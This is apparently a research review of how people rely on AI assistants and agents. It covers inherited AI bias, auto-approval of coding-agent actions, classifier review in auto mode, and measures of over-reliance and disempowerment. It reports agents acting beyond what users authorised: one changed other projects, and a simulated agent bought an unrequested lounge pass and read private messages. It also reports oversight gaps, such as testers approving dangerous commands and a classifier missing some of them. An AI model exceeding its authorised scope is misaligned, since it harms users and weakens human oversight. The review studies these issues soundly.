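People who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after it was gone, on a task that others did almost perfectly. They had picked up one false rule but could still do the task, so general carelessness does not explain the mistakes. In the second phase of the 2023 experiments, they got only 1% or 2% of the pictures with 60% dark cells wrong, although these were about as hard as the pictures with 40% dark cells, on which they repeated the AI's mistakes. They also tended to apply the false rule to new pictures with equal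 numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer.

Most participants noticed the AI's errors, including about 81% in the second 2023 experiment, so noticing an AI's errors does not always keep people from learning to make the same ones. The 2026 results suggest that a warning may help, but the difference between 24% and 15% was not significant.

These replications all come from the same researchers and use nearly the same task, which was easy, unfamiliar and involved no real patients. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides separate evidence from several other tasks that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves. Vicente and Matute always ran the test without AI straight after the AI phase, so their experiments cannot show whether the false rule would last until the next day.

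### Would people then delegate again?

After using an AI, people can give up sooner, lose skill or keep the AI's bias. These effects can occur separately, and none of them is a decision to delegate. In the studies of persistence, colonoscopy and inherited bias, the researchers or clinics decided when the AI was available, so the people studied could not choose whether to use it again.

A person who gives up sooner might turn to an AI because working alone has become less attractive, or might leave the problem unsolved, as the participants who pressed "skip" did. A person who has lost skill has a good reason to delegate if they notice the loss and the AI is now more accurate than they are. But a doctor who misses more adenomas than before may never find out. The loss would then affect patients without making the doctor more inclined to use AI.

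Inherited bias could make people more or less willing to decide alone. Someone who has absorbed an AI's way of classifying pictures may feel able to do without it. But they will also agree with the AI when it is wrong, and so may think it more accurate than it is. In the first 2023 experiment described above, people who made more of the AI's errors rated it as more accurate (a correlation of 0.61), but in the second the correlation was close to zero. Initial trust in the AI could also explain the first result, since people who trusted it from the start could have both copied more of its errors and rated it as more accurate.

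The simplest way to test the link would be to change the end of the fraction experiment. After the three problems without help, the researchers could bring back the sidebar and let everyone, including the control group, choose whether to use it for several new problems. They would need to pay participants for correct answers, so that giving up meant earning less, and include the unexposed control group and delayed follow-up described earlier.

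Even then, a correlation between skipping problems and choosing AI would not prove that one caused the other, since people who dislike fractions would do both. The researchers would have to change effort, skill or bias separately before participants chose whether to use AI. For example, they could give a random half of the AI group enough practice to catch up with those who had worked alone. If that half then used the assistant less than the other half, missing skill would be part of the reason people return to it. Paying a random half for each serious attempt would test the role of effort in the same way. To test bias, they could reteach a random half the correct rule for the tissue pictures and see whether that half became less willing to ask the AI.

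## Giving AI agents standing permission to act

An AI agent is a system with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, sending messages or buying things. People can give an agent standing permission to do something, such as answer recruiters' emails, so that one choice covers many later actions.

Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that a user typically gave about four instructions per session, each leading to around ten actions. Some actions, such as reading a file, need no approval. A user who turns off approval requests for the rest makes one decision instead of dozens.

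Users seem more willing to let an AI decide how to do a task than what to do. An AI model that analyzed the sessions attributed about 70% of the decisions about what to do to users, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission can still cover more than the user intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project. The agent changed other projects too.

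### Auto-approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

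One explanation is growing complacency. Salerno and her co-authors interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. These accounts are self-reported, and the researchers suspect they understate the problem.

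Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) confirms that developers supervise agents this way, and found that they also set limits in advance, plan with the agent and review its work afterwards. Approving every step may be a poor use of attention when a programmer can run the finished code and see whether it works.

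The rise in interruptions only modestly supports this view. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rate also depends on how many actions a turn contains. Interruptions per turn rose by a factor of about 1.8, so if experienced users' turns contained more than 1.8 times as many actions, they interrupted less often per action than beginners did. It is also unclear from the two published averages whether the same people auto-approved and interrupted.

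People can also monitor an agent actively and still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they found few defects as on tasks where they found most of them. In a randomised trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), professional analysts working with a coding agent chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, although the researchers had picked that option at random.

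The pattern could also come from selection, the statistical problem described earlier. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay for 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 do, the share who auto-approve will rise from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The people who stayed were certainly unusual, because the data covered only those who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day.

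Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It adds that some people may have wanted auto-approval from the start but taken a while to change the default setting, which required them to approve each action by hand.

To find out how much of the rise in auto-approval is due to selection, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session and compare those who stayed with those who left. If individuals who stayed auto-approved no more at session 750 than at session 10, selection would explain the rise. If they auto-approved more, researchers would next check whether they interrupted auto-approved sessions when the agent was about to do something harmful. Users who are still monitoring the agent should catch most such actions even after hundreds of sessions, whereas complacent users should catch fewer over time. Researchers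 could measure this with harmless test actions that look dangerous.

None of these records could establish a carryover effect. To establish one, an experimenter would have to turn auto-approval on for a random half of new users, turn it off after a few weeks, and compare how often users in each half then turned it on themselves.

### What a high approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Such rates suggest that users approve requests reflexively but don't prove it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

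Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. People evidently don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and a request to run one command leaves little room for such a preference. The gap also fits with users mostly deciding what to do and leaving the steps to the agent.

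Many users did not approve every request individually. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had either told the agent not to ask again about commands or worked with permission requests switched off. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

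People who grant standing permission after dozens of interruptions may do so more from impatience than trust. One developer told Salerno's team that approving requests defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If an agent learned from past clicks which actions to take without asking, it could treat a tired user's habit of approving requests as lasting permission.

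Permission requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the user had received a request that did not make the action's effects clear. For instance, a request may show only a script's name, not what the script will do to the user's files. These reports cannot show how often auto-approval leads to harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

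### Automatic review as the default

Anthropic has since introduced auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's riskier actions, allowing those it judges safe and blocking the others. After repeated blocks, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic announced the mode as an optional preview in March and opened it to all users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

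By default, users used to approve each action themselves, but now they delegate that job unless they change the setting. Anthropic left fixed settings alone and said that people who had chosen another default might get a single message asking whether they wanted to switch. The change therefore mostly affected people who had never expressed a preference.

The new default also makes later usage figures harder to interpret. Before August, a session without manual approval usually meant that someone had chosen to work that way. After that, the default alone could increase the number of such sessions, even if no one's trust or habits changed.

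Anthropic defends the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier would have allowed, so having both check every command would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

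Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, although people who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Fatigue can explain only some of the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The earlier formula for the benefit of checking shows why such approval protects so little. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause £500 of damage. A permission request is then worth 45p to a user who would catch 90% of the harmful requests, but only about 7p to one who would catch 13.6%. The second user clicks nearly as often for a fraction of the protection, and may feel safer than they are because they approved everything personally.

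The testers worked in a test environment, so they had little to lose and may have checked less than they would on their own code. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these users had chosen their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

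Automatic review also makes mistakes. Simon Willison, a software developer who accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In March, it had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic conceded then that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. A user who caught 95% of dangerous commands would let through fewer than half as many as the classifier does.

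The total harm also depends on how much an agent does. Testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands under automatic review before more got through than with the testers. Auto mode lets agents work longer without a person, but an eightfold increase seems unlikely in ordinary use.

### Email, travel and purchases

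Anthropic's figures describe its own products, and it benefits commercially when customers let agents work for longer. The figures are also mostly about programming. In the February study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's service for outside developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic notes that code is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it. People can't test an email or a non-refundable ticket purchase this way before it takes effect. The October change reached apps that people use for other work, but the published comparison with manual approval covered only Claude Code.

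No similar usage records for shopping, email or browser agents seem to be public. The closest comparison is an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

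One group approved every action. For another, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The last group set a standing rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Permission design | Participants | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about unrequested actions |
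|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, but seldom because they had given the agent standing permission. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 on the day. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

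Yan cannot explain why this group approved so much. The approval rate was higher partly because people with a "never" rule did not see the request. But that cannot explain why a smaller share of actions was blocked, since that share includes the actions stopped by "never" rules. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

People sometimes welcome actions they didn't request. In every group, more than 80% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help. Better evidence of a lapse comes from 56 cases in which people with an "ask" rule had said beforehand that the agent should never take the action in question. They later approved the action in 24 of those cases.

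The automatic review in this experiment flagged every unrequested action but, unlike Anthropic's, left the decision to the participants, who approved nearly half of those actions. The protection this gives people depends on how well they answer, whereas a classifier that blocks actions itself does not rely on their attention, though it may also block something they wanted.

Yan's participants gave outright permission in only 7% of their rules, whereas most of the command-line users of Claude Code had at some point told it to stop asking. The two groups differed in many ways, including what was at stake and how well they knew their tools. Yan's participants also wrote their rules before seeing any permission requests from the agent, while the programmers may have seen hundreds. Repeated requests may themselves push people towards standing permissions. Yan's simulated day was too short to test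 this, since the whole study took about 11 minutes, and nobody had to live with the resulting purchases or messages. A more direct test would let people revise their rules after a week of real requests.

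## When reliance on a consumer assistant is over-reliance

Over-reliance on an assistant is reliance that leaves a person worse off, by some chosen standard, than an available alternative would, such as checking the answer or deciding alone. How often someone uses an assistant does not show whether they rely on it too much. A person who asks for 40 spreadsheet formulas a day and sees at once whether each one works may lose nothing, but someone who asks a single question all year, about whether to stop taking a medicine, may lose a great deal by acting on a wrong answer.

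By at least four reasonable standards, a person relies too much on an assistant if they get more answers wrong, if the habit's harms outweigh its benefits, if they lose an ability they need, or if the decision is no longer really theirs. These standards can conflict. A student who copies a correct proof has the right answer but doesn't learn how to prove it. Someone who ignores good advice about a pension makes their own decision and ends up poorer.

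### Accuracy

A simple measure of over-reliance is how often people follow wrong advice. About ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took this approach, counting the acceptance of any wrong answer as over-reliance and the rejection of any right answer as under-reliance. This count of over-reliance includes errors that people would have made without the advice, as many participants in the bat-and-ball experiments would have.

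Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this problem by recording each person's answer before they see the AI's. They leave out the cases where the two already agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrects by following the AI / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers that the person keeps despite the AI / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

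Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A perfect score on both would require knowing every time whether the person or the AI was right.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI gave advice without an explanation, participants corrected 30% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and kept 72% of their correct answers when it was wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the share of wrong answers corrected to 39%, a barely statistically significant increase, and hardly changed the share of correct answers kept.

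These people look too reluctant to follow advice, but the verdict depends on how often the AI is wrong. The model was right about 86% of reviews in general, whereas the researchers had picked eight that it got right and eight that it got wrong. On that selection, it was no better than a coin toss. If participants had reacted in the same way to a normal mix of reviews, they would have got about 65% right, compared with 86% for someone who copied every answer. (This assumes that the model's errors fall equally on reviews that people find easy and hard.)

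Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, mixes up two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall. They may also follow it about the right number of times but on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

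reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

They then compare four scores. *R* is the best that a perfectly rational person could do by choosing between the two answers with all the information on view. *R*₀ is the score from always using whichever source is better on average. *R*ᵐ is the score of a rational person who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, and *B* is the real person's score. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

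reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Suppose someone answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and then sees an assistant's answers. The assistant gets 85 right and the person gets 81. They disagree on 20. Twelve of those are about general facts, and the assistant is right on ten of them. The other eight are about the person's own circumstances, and the person is right on six of them. The best policy is for the person to follow the assistant on general facts and keep their own answers about their circumstances, which gives 89 right answers. So *R* is 89 and *R*₀ is 85.

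| How the person settles the 20 disagreements | Right out of 100 | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the assistant on general facts only | 89 | 83% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the assistant | 85 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it on 12, chosen at random | 83.4 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 1.4 |
| Never follows it | 81 | 0% | 100% | 2 | 0 |

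The person who follows the assistant on 12 questions at random relies on it exactly as often as they should, but still does worse than someone who follows it every time. The first person needs to learn which questions the assistant is good at, and advising them to trust it less would not help.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on it too much. People did follow the AI more than was ideal, but this hardly lowered their results. They did worse than an imaginary rational person would have, mostly because they followed the AI on the wrong questions. The size of that shortfall is uncertain, because the main calculation gave the rational person almost perfect knowledge of whether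 the participant or the AI was right on each question. A coarser calculation that Guo and colleagues ran as a check supported the same conclusion.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

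Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. In the example, only the person with 89 right answers meets that standard. The standard is sensible for a hospital that employs experts to work with a machine, but too strict for someone at home. A person who cannot tell which answers are doubtful does best by always using the better source. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for errors that follow no pattern.

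### Cost and benefit

Accuracy doesn't measure the effort it takes to get a better answer. The person in the example could ask the assistant first, then check its answers by working out their own. If they do this well, they correct six of the assistant's errors and wrongly overturn two of its good answers, which raises the total from 85 to 89 but requires checking all 100.

Checking every answer is therefore worthwhile only if a check costs less than 4% of what the person gains by being right rather than wrong. If a check takes six minutes and the person values their time at £10 an hour, each check costs £1, so being right would have to be worth more than £25. Someone who wants to know which of two films is shorter does better to copy the assistant's answer, even though it will sometimes be wrong. But when the question is whether a £400 flight is refundable, the check is worth £16 (4% of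 £400), and skipping it is over-reliance.

The earlier formula for the benefit of checking left out the good answers that a check can spoil. With those included:

benefit of checking = (chance the assistant is wrong × chance the check corrects it − chance it is right × chance the check spoils it) × value of a right answer

In the example, each check is worth (0.15 × 0.40 − 0.85 × 0.024) × value, or about 4% of the value of a right answer, so checking all 100 questions gains about four right answers. The person can do better by choosing what to check. If 25 of the questions are about their own circumstances, they can skip the other 75, where they would have kept the assistant's answer anyway. They then gain the same four right answers from 25 checks, which makes each check worth about 16% of a right answer.

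This kind of checking becomes less useful the more accurate the assistant is. If the assistant were right on 98 questions and the person still corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates, checking would lower the total to about 96.5. At those rates, the person's own judgment does more harm than good as a check once the assistant is more than about 94% accurate. Checking against a reliable document, such as the airline's terms, would still help because it would seldom overturn a correct answer.

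High stakes can justify a check even when errors are very rare. If a wrong answer about combining two medicines would do £5,000 of harm, and the assistant gets one in 200 such questions wrong, calling a pharmacist who would catch nearly every error saves about £25 per question on average, which is well worth a phone call. People seem to take stakes into account to some extent. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

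By this standard, people barely over-relied on a chatbot when they went back to it for easy tasks on which it saved no time, since they lost only a few seconds.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

An assistant's good record gives people a reason to doubt themselves when they disagree with it. Suppose a person working alone gets 80% of two-option questions right, and their errors are unrelated to the assistant's. If the assistant is 85% accurate, it will be right in 59% of their disagreements. If it is 98% accurate, it will be right in 92% of them. A sensible person with no other evidence would side with the 98% accurate assistant every time, and so would follow all of its errors.

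Someone who is right 80% of the time alone, and who always follows an assistant that is right 98% of the time, would have a relative self-reliance of zero, the worst possible score, but would be right more often. A high rate of following wrong answers is therefore poor evidence of over-reliance when wrong answers are rare. It becomes evidence of automation bias only if the person had better information at hand, such as a copy of their lease. The review by Lyell and Coiera suggested that a good record can also make people less careful.

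### How reliable current assistants are

The best models now make few mistakes on simple questions, but their reliability still varies with the task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When success required a correct answer every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the five averaged 86%.

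Accuracy on a single try matters more than consistency to someone who asks one question. Consistency matters when a person concludes from one good answer that the assistant can handle all questions of that kind, or has it do the same job every day. If an assistant is 97% accurate and its errors are random, the chance of at least one error in ten answers is about 26%.

Assistants probably do better on everyday questions than on these, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A person who has only typed questions to an assistant therefore has little evidence about how well it will read a photograph of a form.

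Voting rules are a harder case. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned ahead of the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the website.

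Other tests give different figures, partly because they count different things. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) classed 12% of answers to general questions in English as inaccurate or outdated, and 29% once it included incomplete or unclear answers. The institute chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the questions were probably harder than average. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots.

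States United's *AI and Elections* explains that voting is a difficult subject because deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between states and thousands of local areas, and change with every election. An assistant can give a rule that is correct for another year or the state next door, and the voter may miss a deadline as a result.

A voter can also easily check such an answer on the election office's website. If 14% of answers are wrong and the website would correct nearly all of them, a check is worth almost 14% of the value of a right answer, more than three times as much as in the earlier example. For anyone who would mind losing their vote, that makes a two-minute check worthwhile, however good the assistant has been at other things.

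### Retained ability

A person can get accurate answers with little effort and still lose an ability they will need. Some losses don't matter, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss matters if the person will have to manage without the assistant, needs the skill to judge the assistant's answers, or values the skill for its own sake. A nurse who can't estimate a plausible dose is therefore worse off than an office worker who has forgotten long division.

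The standards of accuracy and cost can miss over-reliance that has weakened a person's ability to judge the assistant's answers. Suppose the person in the example stops thinking about their own circumstances, and their judgment weakens until they are right in only four of the eight disagreements about those circumstances. Checking would then correct four errors and spoil four good answers, so by both standards they would be right to copy everything. But they would get only 85 answers right, when they could once have got 89. Researchers who measured reliance only after this loss would find nothing wrong.

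Whether someone has over-relied in this sense depends on what they could have done otherwise, which is hard to know. The evidence reviewed earlier is stronger on missed practice than on experts losing skills they already had. People's own impressions are weaker evidence still. In Milton, Ajmani and colleagues' *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, one programmer said his coding skills were beginning to atrophy as he spent more time reviewing code and less writing it. He may be right, but he may also have become better at reviewing code, and the survey did not test anyone's ability.

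Whether reliance is excessive also depends on the person's purpose. Another participant knew they had "completely depended" on AI to pass a maths class. This worked if they only wanted the grade, but if they need the maths for the next course, they relied on AI too much, even if every answer was correct.

### Whether the decision remains the person's own

Accuracy is of limited use for decisions that depend on what a person cares about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. An assistant can describe a job offer fairly, recommend accepting it, and still lead someone to a choice that suits most people but not them.

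Sharma and colleagues have made the largest attempt to measure this. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other roles or lead them to put pay and titles above the creative work they care about. They might also send, unchanged, a cover letter Claude drafted that leaves out their real motives.

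The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Because a conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to be an issue, such as coding help, and another rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". For actions, "moderate" describes someone who regularly asks "what should I do" and hands over significant decisions, while "severe" describes someone who hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

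| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, and those in which people hand over their actions are the rarest. At the moderate level, though, handing over actions is the most common problem. Someone who asks whether to take a job, then how to resign, then what to tell their family would probably be a moderate case, so the figures for severe cases are a poor measure of over-reliance in ordinary follow-on decisions.

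The rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, as did roughly 5% of those on health and on society and culture. For software development, the figure was below 1%. (A chart in Anthropic's summary puts relationships nearer to 9.5%.)

These figures do not count people who came to harm. Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for disempowerment to a patient's position with a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Whether that disempowers the patient depends on what the doctor does. Deference is also not harmful in itself, since someone who doesn't care where they eat may be glad to let the assistant choose.

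Mistakes by the rating model affect the rarest categories most. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 10,000 as "severe" for actions, those mistakes would make up more than half of that category.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, because most people who regret a message will not tell the chatbot. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study had no such messages for comparison.

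In most conversations with at least moderate potential to distort actions, people asked for instructions and accepted them with little resistance. They typically came back with each new decision, without delegating more over time. This is repeated delegation outside the laboratory, but usage records cannot show that one answer led to the next request.

People's ratings of their conversations are a poor guide to whether they kept control. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The share fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted, or judged, against their own values. It stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The high ratings could also mean that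 many of the conversations did people good. People who give ratings are not typical users, and they were rating whole conversations rather than particular pieces of advice.

For a more direct test, researchers could ask people facing a real choice to rank what matters to them, let a random half discuss the choice with an assistant, and ask everyone to rank the same things again a month later. If the assistant users' choices fitted both rankings as well as other people's did, their decisions would seem to have remained their own. A changed ranking would be harder to interpret, because good advice can also change what a person thinks is important.

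### Heavy use, distress and bad decisions

Surveys of "AI dependence" and "problematic use" measure something other than over-reliance. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic use as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. The idea comes from research on gaming and internet addiction. Typical signs are preoccupation, lost sleep, hiding one's use from others and turning to the technology to relieve anxiety. A person could ask an assistant about everything and copy every answer without showing any of these signs.

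Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 American adults in August 2025, a year after asking them why they used AI. Problematic use was low, averaging 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024 scored higher a year later. This link was explained mainly by using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties, and much less by how often people used it.

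The evidence for that last point is limited. The researchers measured emotional use, frequency and problematic use in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Their adapted problematic-use scale also asks about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to emotional use. Some of the correlation between emotional and problematic use (0.69) may therefore come from asking similar questions twice. The researchers also left out two of the scale's original items, on irritability when AI is unavailable and on failed attempts to cut down. These are among the clearest signs of lost control, but another scale in the survey covered them.

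People also use "dependent" in a different sense from existing dependence scales. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, 74 of the 290 young adults agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots. On average, these 74 disagreed with the statements on the scales, including one about feeling uneasy or upset when they could not use a chatbot. They typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length did not clearly differ between the groups. Participants described dependence in terms of constant use, saving effort, and handing over their learning, decisions and emotional life.

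Their description comes closer to delegation than the addiction scales do, but it still does not identify bad decisions. A person who feels anxious whenever an assistant is offline may still check each answer twice, while someone who feels no such anxiety may sign a contract because of an assistant's answer that the terms were standard. A distress scale would identify the first person. Identifying the second would require a record of the assistant's answer, what else the person could have known and how the decision turned out, which neither survey collected.

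## What makes users check answers and keep decisions

Researchers have tested many ways to make people think before seeing an AI's answer or examine it more closely afterwards, but far fewer ways to change whether people delegate the next decision to the AI. Getting someone to check one answer does not necessarily make them less likely to ask the AI for another.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

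In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a doctor stop and think when deciding, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice before modern chatbots existed. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

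Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
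| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy, and on the questions the AI got wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the scored questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. That gap may be due to chance, but forcing could also have made people reject some good advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a simple delay.

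Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people liked the most effective designs least. Their evidence is mainly correlational. Participants who trusted the AI more and were keener to use it did worse when it was wrong. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 with immediate suggestions and 3.62 with forcing, and trust averaged 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex.

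Forcing has not always worked. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Answering first can also cause problems. Romeo and Conti describe a study of radiologists and cardiologists in which doctors who gave their own diagnosis first sometimes stuck to it when the AI disagreed. When the AI agreed, they could come to trust it too much in later cases. An assistant that confirms someone's view may therefore make them more willing to rely on it next time, even if they answered first.

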